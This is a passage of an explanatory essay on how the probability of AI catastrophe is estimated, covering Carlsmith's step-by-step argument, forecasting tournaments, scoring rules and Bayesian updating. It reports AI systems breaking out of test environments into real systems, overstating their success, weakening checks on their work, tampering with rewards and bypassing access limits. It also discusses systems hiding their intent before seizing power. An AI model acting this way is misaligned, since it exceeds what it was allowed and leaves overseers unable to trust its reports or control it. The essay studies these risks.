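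In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without new figures for the steps. Changing the first two steps is enough to produce roughly that total, though that may not be why he raised it. Companies now sell AI agents that work through long tasks by themselves. If someone therefore treats feasibility and incentives as certain, multiplying the other four original credences gives 9.9%.

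Carlsmith called the 2021 figure "highly-unstable". His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he put low and high values into every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He published the numbers mainly because he thought phrases such as "significant risk" would make it harder to disagree productively.

### What the record says about companies

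The incentives and damage steps depend partly on whether companies will release a product they know to be risky when a rival might release one first. Companies have done this many times, inside and outside the AI industry. Pressure from a customer can have a similar effect, as when Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the *Challenger* launch after NASA officials objected to a delay.

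The AI companies' conduct in 2026 adds to the record. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some releases and paused some training after their models broke into outside computer systems, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by the spring it was producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) faster than it could check them. It then froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for faults. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. So competition didn't stop Anthropic from spending time and money on safety, although its checks had already fallen behind when it acted.

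Carlsmith's historical comparisons are also mixed. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. But nuclear accidents led several countries to use less nuclear power, and people have mostly refrained from cloning humans. This record supports a fairly high probability that somebody will use a dangerous system while the danger is disputed. It is weaker evidence of what governments would do after a trillion dollars of damage, because there are few comparable cases. One is Chernobyl, which caused about $770 billion of damage by one estimate.

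### Counting AI systems that act against instructions

The difficulty and damage steps also depend on how often AI systems do things their developers or users have tried to prevent. Until recently the evidence was mostly anecdotes and laboratory demonstrations, but companies have begun to publish counts of such cases.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In three of them, or about one in 47,000, Claude got out of a partner company's test environment and broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from a batch of sessions the review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120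 million.

These rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they describe nearly the same incidents. The higher rate is the better guide to what happens when a model has a hacking task and a way out, while the lower one is closer to the rate across everything Anthropic's models do in testing and training. A forecaster who wants a base rate for the damage step must decide which of these conditions a superhuman AI's situation would resemble, so the reference class problem arises again within this step.

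The reference class problem also arises with milder misbehaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In a public collection of sessions, 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and 1.9% contained a severe case of one weakening the checks on its work without permission. The shares were 0.1% and 0.0% in sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. The two collections differed in their models, tasks and users, and the counts don't show which is more like the work that companies will give to more capable systems.

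Tests may also give a different rate from ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with right and wrong explanations moving the success rate in opposite directions. The gap is reassuring about those six models, but it means that a frequency measured in tests can't simply be used in the chain as the frequency for real use.

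Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Together, these findings show that trained systems sometimes cross limits that people set for them, but that severe cases have so far been rare and done little harm.

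A rare event per session can still be nearly certain overall. If each session has a probability *p* of an incident and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in 120 million, the chance of at least one incident is 63% after 120 million sessions and more than 99.9% after a billion. Carlsmith's damage step requires *some* systems to misbehave, not all of them, so heavy use makes the step more likely. But it also requires a trillion dollars of damage, and nobody knows how the frequency of AI incidents falls as their severity rises, whereas scientists do know this for asteroids.

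The rate can also change with how a model is trained, unlike the death rate at fifty, which is fairly stable from one year to the next. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did nothing as bad. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can cause this behaviour, and therefore that better training can reduce it. But Anthropic warns that future incidents may have different causes from those it has seen.

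Incident counts would also be harder to interpret for superhuman systems. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because seizing power too early would risk detection. A low rate of misbehaviour among such systems could mean that they were safe or that they were waiting. Present models give little information about how to tell the difference, because the recorded incidents are only those that investigators detected by reading transcripts, sometimes with another model's help.

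### Models that take their rates from data

Researchers have started to build this kind of evidence into formal models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends writing out as many credible accident scenarios as possible, often with event or fault trees, and giving each step a probability. Where steps affect one another, it uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show how the probability of one event depends on others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to cyberattacks, which are a natural place to start because they happen often and their victims can add up the losses.

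*R-BED* (2026) uses a short version of the chain for a single AI product. The expected loss is the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure causes harm despite the safeguards, times the average size of the harm. Zhang's figures can supply the first probability. If 1.8% of coding sessions contain a severe overstatement, 1 in 1,000 of those harms a customer, and the average harm costs £50,000 (the last two figures are invented), the expected loss is 90 pence a session. At Transluce's rate of 0.1%, it is 5 pence a session.

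A company could tolerate that uncertainty, and would soon learn from its bills which figure was closer. *R-BED* still warns that the formula is only an identity, not a validated way to forecast losses. The same is true of Carlsmith's multiplication. The chain rule guarantees a correct answer if the inputs are correct, but the inputs have to come from elsewhere.

### The step without a record

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still object that decomposition has only moved the unprecedented event into one of the steps. Humanity has never been permanently disempowered, and there are no smaller versions of that outcome from which to estimate how often a trillion-dollar failure would grow into it. Carlsmith supports his 40% with arguments rather than past cases. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of a complete loss of power, but he thinks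 a world that had let failures become that destructive would be in serious trouble.

The next table keeps his other five credences and changes only this one.

| Chance of disempowerment, given the earlier steps | Final product |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 4% | 0.51% |
| 0.4% | 0.05% |

The product varies over the same two orders of magnitude as the unknown step, the chance of disempowerment. By comparison, better evidence about the damage step might raise its probability from 50% to 80%, which would raise the product only from 4.0% to 6.3%. However much people learn about companies and present-day models, the product will remain about as uncertain as the chance of disempowerment.

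This is a strong objection to presenting the 5% as a measurement, but a weaker argument that decomposition achieves nothing. No step can have a probability above 100%, so if Carlsmith's first four credences are right, this route to catastrophe has a probability of at most 13.5%, even if disempowerment is certain to follow the damage. People who think 5% is too high or too low can also see which number they need to change.

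The ceiling is uncertain, however, because the difficulty step is also partly new. Records of present models are relevant, but the step concerns systems more capable than any of them. If that step were certain instead of 40% likely, the ceiling would rise to 34%.

A defender of the method might split disempowerment again. Carlsmith lists things that could help a system gain power, including hacking, money, control of automated factories, influence over people and cooperation between copies of itself. Some of these have records. Security firms, for example, know a good deal about how often attackers get into protected networks. But those records describe human attackers, and the defences that matter would have to work against a more capable opponent trying several routes at once. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.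 A planning system that had defeated one safeguard might also use what it gained to attack the next, which doesn't happen when a reactor's pumps fail. So further splitting may produce more steps with records but still leave none for the crucial step, whether people could regain control.

### Dependence, long chains and missing routes

Forecasters can make a different kind of error when the steps influence one another. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each has a 50% chance when considered alone. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If either all three happen or none do, it is 50%. The chain rule gives the right answer in both cases, provided that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps happened. In the second case, those probabilities are 50%, 100% and 100%, and a forecaster who uses 50% for all three has forgotten to make that assumption.

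Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to a pessimistic view of AI, in which each of three steps has a 90% chance, and an optimistic view, in which each has a 10% chance. Each step is then 50% likely, and treating the steps as independent would put the chance of all three at 12.5%. The correct figure is the average of 72.9% and 0.1%, or 36.5%. It is higher because the first step, if it happens, makes the pessimistic view much more credible and raises the chance of the second step to 82%.

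Carlsmith raises this problem himself. He writes that people may find it hard to fully imagine that an earlier step has come true, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suggest cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely each event is and how events would affect one another. They doubt that event and fault trees are enough alone, because an AI catastrophe would involve politics and economics as well as broken components. Cross-impact analysis makes the assumptions about dependence explicit, but for the unprecedented steps those assumptions are still the experts' opinions.

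Adding steps can also push the answer down. Many people hesitate to give any claim about the future more than 90%. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%, even if the extra steps add no real uncertainty. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". As a check, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three steps with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of things going well and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. These checks are modest evidence, since he made all the estimates himself and, as he admits, was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He adds that a very short chain can make the answer too high, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

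Some catastrophes would not follow the listed steps. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. A system that falls short of Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. He therefore describes the product of the steps' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He does not count catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Omitting routes can matter a great deal. If there were five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

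Some routes to catastrophe may not suit a chain of steps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that event trees need an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control might lack. If people handed one decision after another to machines because each handover saved money, no single failure would serve as the trigger. The paper instead explores mapping who controls what and looking for ways that control could become unsafe. This can reveal weaknesses that a chain would miss, but it doesn't give a probability.

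### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In the contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates accepted Carlsmith's general structure and asked what happens when people are very unsure about each step. The essay considers the risk from an out-of-control AI once someone has invented human-level AI, without a 2070 deadline. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. A computer then picked one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

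Most of the products were small, because a very low answer at one step can't be offset later. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and even a final step at 100% doesn't raise that total. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, and readers objected that this was the wrong average for someone deciding how to bet. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.7%. One reader noticed that Bates gave a 7.6% chance to worlds in which the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7% to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. This criticism seems decisive if the simulated worlds are, as Bates describes them, possibilities and we don't know which one we are in.

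Another reader thought the more basic mistake was to mix different people's answers. Suppose the optimistic and pessimistic views in the three-step example belong to two people. Their totals are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. If a computer draws each step from either person at random, the average product falls to 12.5%, because most of the simulated forecasters are optimistic about one step and pessimistic about another. Taking the geometric mean of odds over the mixtures lowers the figure again, to about 3%, even though no new information about AI has been added since the 36.5% average.

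Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread of results. A house might have a 50% yearly risk of fire if a certain bad electrician wired it and a 1% risk otherwise. The owner would do better to find out who did the wiring than to average the two risks. Bates likewise looked for the step that best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones, and chose the one about whether humans could contain an AI that had begun to gain power. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts also differed most from the rest on this step. They put the chance of bringing such a system back under control at about one in four, while the others put it at about one in two.

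## What the disagreement among forecasters shows, and whether evidence can narrow it

The experts and the other respondents in Bates's survey might have disagreed less if they had talked to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a larger scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats would kill everyone by 2100, and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

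### How far apart the forecasters were

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for AI as Normal Technology gives the spread of forecasts for AI causing human extinction by 2100. A quarter of each group answered at or below the figure in the first column, and a quarter at or above the figure in the last.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

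The medians differ by a factor of eight, implying 240 million expected deaths in one case and 30 million in the other. The AI experts differed even more among themselves, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 8.

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits the explanation, but someone who sincerely expects AI to be harmless until it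 becomes far more capable would also make extreme forecasts only for distant dates.

Participants gave more practical reasons too. They argued mostly through written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Some results suggest that the numbers are arbitrary. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. Answers that depend so heavily on the form of the question are unlikely to reflect settled credences. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this.

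In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear war and disease. Their AI estimates therefore seem to reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, as well as beliefs about AI. The choice of participants also matters. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

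Some estimates can be well founded even when forecasters disagree widely, however. NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a space shuttle a thousand times higher than its managers did, and the engineers were about right. They had reasons that an outsider could examine, so the institute next looked for the reasons behind the disagreement about AI.

### Where the two sides started from

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the follow-up study, held in spring 2023. It included 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's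 fell from 25% to 20%.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. Both sides also saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried side's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

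Over the next thousand years, the worried side gave a 40% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about timing. The two sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are ordinary disagreements about causes, and some can be investigated.

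The institute also found a deeper difference, which looks very much like a choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as when humans wiped out large mammals. Hanson and Freitas-Groff would recognise both records. The worried participants were also readier to trust arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future.

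The spread of forecasts has a structure that arbitrary guesses would lack, but part of that structure comes from the reference class problem. Forecasters need strong evidence to move far from the reference class they start with, whether that is slow change, which makes extinction within a lifetime seem unlikely, or extinct species such as mammoths, which makes it seem likely.

People who disagree this much are often unsure of their own answers too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a large panel of experts about the future of AI and found that about half of the total variation in their answers came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. We might expect this on a hard question about which nobody has decisive evidence.

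The same panel provides the newest comparable figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

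| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians aren't directly comparable to the 3% from 2022, which was for extinction only, with no specified pace of AI improvement. The medians also leave out outcomes in which humans permanently lose control but few people die.

The panel's superforecasters were slightly more worried than its experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the experts gave 62%. Forecasters can evidently doubt that AI will cause extinction and still expect it to do serious harm.

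### What the tournament got wrong about AI

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, so people can see which group did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

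| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The same rapid improvement in language models probably lay behind all four results, so they are not independent. If we treat each column as a single forecaster and the four results as one surprise, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. Treating the results as independent would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate.

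The participants' forecasts of AI progress were too low four times out of four, so a forecaster who takes "forecasts about AI" as the reference class will adjust the next one upwards. But the same participants were too optimistic about clean technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. A forecaster who takes "forecasts about new technology" as the reference class therefore won't know which way to adjust.

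The past pace of progress is a different kind of base rate, and it did better. A simple rule that extended existing trends beat the individual forecasters across the 38 questions. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, so the result doesn't show that the rule would have predicted the leap in AI. It does support starting from the trend when estimating what AI will soon be able to do. Rising test scores can also help estimate when superhuman AI will arrive, but they don't provide a rate at which such systems escape control, because the record contains no catastrophes.

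Accuracy on the short-term questions also did not show whose estimates of extinction to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' scores on those questions and their views on long-term risks, and the most accurate quarter were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that even an enormous forecasting record would not help. They use the *logarithmic scoring rule*, under which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. Someone who gives rain a 90% chance scores −0.11 if it rains and −2.3 if it stays dry.

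In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but each must make about a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of scoring better.

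The number is so large because G's habit affects only the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%. Even on those, it costs G an average of about a hundredth of a point or less. Averaged over all the questions, F's lead is therefore of the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck has a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so after *N* questions, luck still moves a forecaster's average score by about

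√(0.1 / *N*).

That is 0.003 after 10,000 questions, thirty times F's lead. After a hundred million it is 0.00003, about a third of the lead, which begins to be detectable. If G's forecasts never go below ε, the number of forecasts needed to detect the lead grows as 1/ε⁴. Under the Brier score, which penalizes such errors even less, it grows as 1/ε⁶, and detecting a 1% floor takes about a trillion forecasts.

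Anyone can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks by checking their lowest forecasts separately. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect such a forecaster, but that is true only of overall scores. Suppose a forecaster, G, gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%, so a few hundred questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on G's forecasts.

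This check is harder to apply to AI catastrophe. Distinguishing a true risk of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take about 30,000 questions instead of 300. Those questions would also have to be about events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. The logarithmic rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens, so a person with a wide range of plausible figures has a reason to report a high one. For example, someone torn equally between 0.01% and 10% does best to report the average, about 5%. But that is also the probability such a person should believe, so the estimate is inflated only if the 10% deserved less weight.

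### Why priors might never wash out

Forecasters' records may not settle the disagreement, and *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that evidence about AI itself won't either. The essay calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The risk of an asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers keep measuring orbits, and every framework has to account for those measurements. With AI, the theory that superhuman systems will kill everyone and the theory that they will turn out well both predict the history so far, in which AI has improved and humanity has survived.

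The argument relies on Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if one isn't. The two final medians in the follow-up study were 20% and 0.12%. A probability of 20% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 raises those odds to 0.2625, a probability of 20.8%. A ratio of 3 raises them to 0.75, a probability of 42.9%.

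| Evidence | Worried forecaster, starting at 20% | Sceptic, starting at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| One observation with a ratio of 1.05 | 20.8% | 0.126% |
| One observation with a ratio of 3 | 42.9% | 0.36% |
| Five independent observations with a ratio of 3 | 98.4% | 23% |
| Five independent observations with a ratio of 1/3 | 0.1% | 0.0005% |

Evidence can widen a disagreement at first. The first observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 roughly doubles the gap in percentage points, even though both forecasters agree about what it means. Five reassuring observations of the same strength, each with a ratio of 1/3, would bring the worried forecaster down to about where the sceptic began. If each had a ratio of 1/1.05, it would take about 110 observations.

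Priors can still wash out when the ratio for each observation is near 1, because many small updates in the same direction add up. For the priors to persist, the ratio for *all* the evidence together must stay near 1, however long the record gets. The essay makes this stronger claim, and adds that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't wash out the priors.

The essay argues that averaging over many theories need not cancel out the extremes, because the weights also depend on the framework. In the version of Bayesian reasoning it uses, a theory's prior weight halves for every extra bit needed to state it, and a theory that is short in one framework's vocabulary may be long in another's. Suppose one group of theories implies a 90% risk and another a 1% risk. A framework that gives the first group 10 times the weight of the second produces an average of 82%, while one with the reverse weights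 produces 9%. The essay accepts that such differences have a limit, set by how hard it is to translate one framework into the other, but nobody has measured this for real views about AI.

The essay also argues that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them, and another that the scare will prompt regulators to act. More evidence could then widen their disagreement.

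Its last argument, about definitions, is that no finite stretch of history can prove a loss is *permanent*, since humanity might recover later, so any workable test will misclassify some possible futures. This problem applies to the loss-of-control half of AI catastrophe, but it matters much less for extinction, which is a definite event. A forecaster can avoid most of the difficulty by setting a time limit, such as asking whether humans will still lack control after 100 years, but would then be estimating something slightly different.

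### Which observations the two sides expect

Both theories predict no catastrophe before superhuman AI exists, so the absence of one so far does little to show which is right. But they could predict different results from safety tests, and participants in the institute's follow-up study treated some of these results as informative.

Of the questions considered that would resolve by 2030, the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find systems with dangerous capabilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted real demonstrations and not just theory. The other side would be reassured if AI improved for years and testers still didn't find these capabilities. However, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow a typical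 gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That average includes the likely case in which the answer is what everyone expected. To show how informative the better questions were, the institute gave the example of a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and the probability of some event at 20%. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate for catastrophe rises to 3.4%, and otherwise it falls to 0.4%. The rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. At least half of the participants on each side had a question roughly this informative or better. So by the participants' own estimates, evidence available by 2030 could have likelihood ratios well away from 1.

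The two sides mostly wanted different evidence, though. The worried participants' best questions concerned research on making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A result that changed one side's views might therefore not change the other's.

Six worried participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. A leap in capability had made these three less worried because of how people responded to it. This is a real example of an event that people can read in opposite ways, but it also shows worried people moving towards the sceptics on the basis of evidence.

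*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that must come before a catastrophe, and on whether each would raise or lower its probability of catastrophe if that event occurred. Its example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources without human direction. The 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models show why the agreement has to come first. One person can cite them as proof that training fails, and another can reply that the companies found the incidents and paused some training.

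The pace of AI progress may be another useful observation. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. These are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 49, so the odds are about 5.4 times higher after rapid progress than after slow progress. Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. By 2030 everyone will be able to see which scenario was closer.

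### Forecasts of arrival have already moved

Opinions about the pace of progress do respond to evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups.

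The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, moved much further, and not always in the same direction. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the group's own scenario, which pointed to later dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

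Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

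The group could revise its forecast so quickly because its model had made a prediction that METR's figures contradicted. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by as much as the group now calculated. For any rival model that had given this a 40% chance, the odds of being right relative to that version rose more than tenfold. Lifland and colleagues still couldn't say with confidence why their model had been wrong.

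Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. Mowshowitz also complained that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. If so, some forecasters were waiting for a source they trusted, or for each other. Participants in the 2023 study had expected something similar, as whether their peers would change their minds was one of the most informative questions for both sides.

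METR's figures are direct evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive. They are relevant to whether it will be catastrophic mainly because an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control it. Reacting to the same report, Paul Christiano called for a pause until safety and security improved, and thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thought it was a realistic possibility, though unlikely, that humanity would lose control during 2027.

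## Whether the argument counts equally against confidence that AI is safe

The lack of a reference class counts against reassurances about AI as much as it counts against warnings. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe and the probability that it doesn't must add up to one, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million is also claiming a 99.9999% chance of avoiding it. A critic who rejects an estimate of 10% because no class of past cases supports it has the same reason to reject an estimate of one in a million.

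Evidence that limits the probability of catastrophe limits the probability of no catastrophe by the same amount. If the reference classes that partly match AI allow a 0.1% to 30% chance of catastrophe, they allow a 70% to 99.9% chance of no catastrophe. This rules out a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as well as a 99% chance.

Very low estimates are still harder to support, because they require a much longer record. About 30 harmless cases are enough to cast serious doubt on a risk of 10%, but it takes about three million to do the same for a risk of one in a million, and Freitas-Groff counted only 81 inventions. Anyone who claims a risk of one in a million therefore needs a theory as well as a record, as astronomers have for asteroids.

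### Giving no number, giving a low number and acting as if it were low

The lack of a reference class may justify declining to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, but it doesn't justify a low estimate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts people's arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who hold that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom, because a valid probability needs earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. Five others say that other catastrophic threats outweigh AI. Nobody can consistently hold both views, because ranking AI below other threats requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

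A government can act as if the risk were low without saying that it is. As with delaying the shuttle launch, a precaution that removes the risk and costs a thousandth as much as the disaster is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%. So a government that refuses to give a number and skips the precaution is acting like one that puts the risk below 0.1%. But it may instead doubt that the precaution would work. If the precaution had only a 1 in 100 chance of working, it would be worth taking only if the risk were above 10%.

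People can also give a fairly low number and still be alarmed by it. A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put the chance of extinction at 2.6%, which means 208 million expected deaths. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with the reviewer but praised him for his alarm, which Harms finds missing in most sceptics.

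Governments can act as if a risk were low even when nobody believes it is. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers the rule that policymakers should avoid choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The rule doesn't specify whether it applies to each choice separately or to many together. If each of 1,000 new AI systems adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, an official who uses a 0.1% threshold will approve all of them, though their combined risk is about 9.5%.

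### Narayanan and Kapoor on overestimates

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly don't give a probability of AI catastrophe. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they say nobody should take any of the tournament's figures too seriously. But they also write that even the superforecasters' estimates "may be vast overestimates", and that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk).

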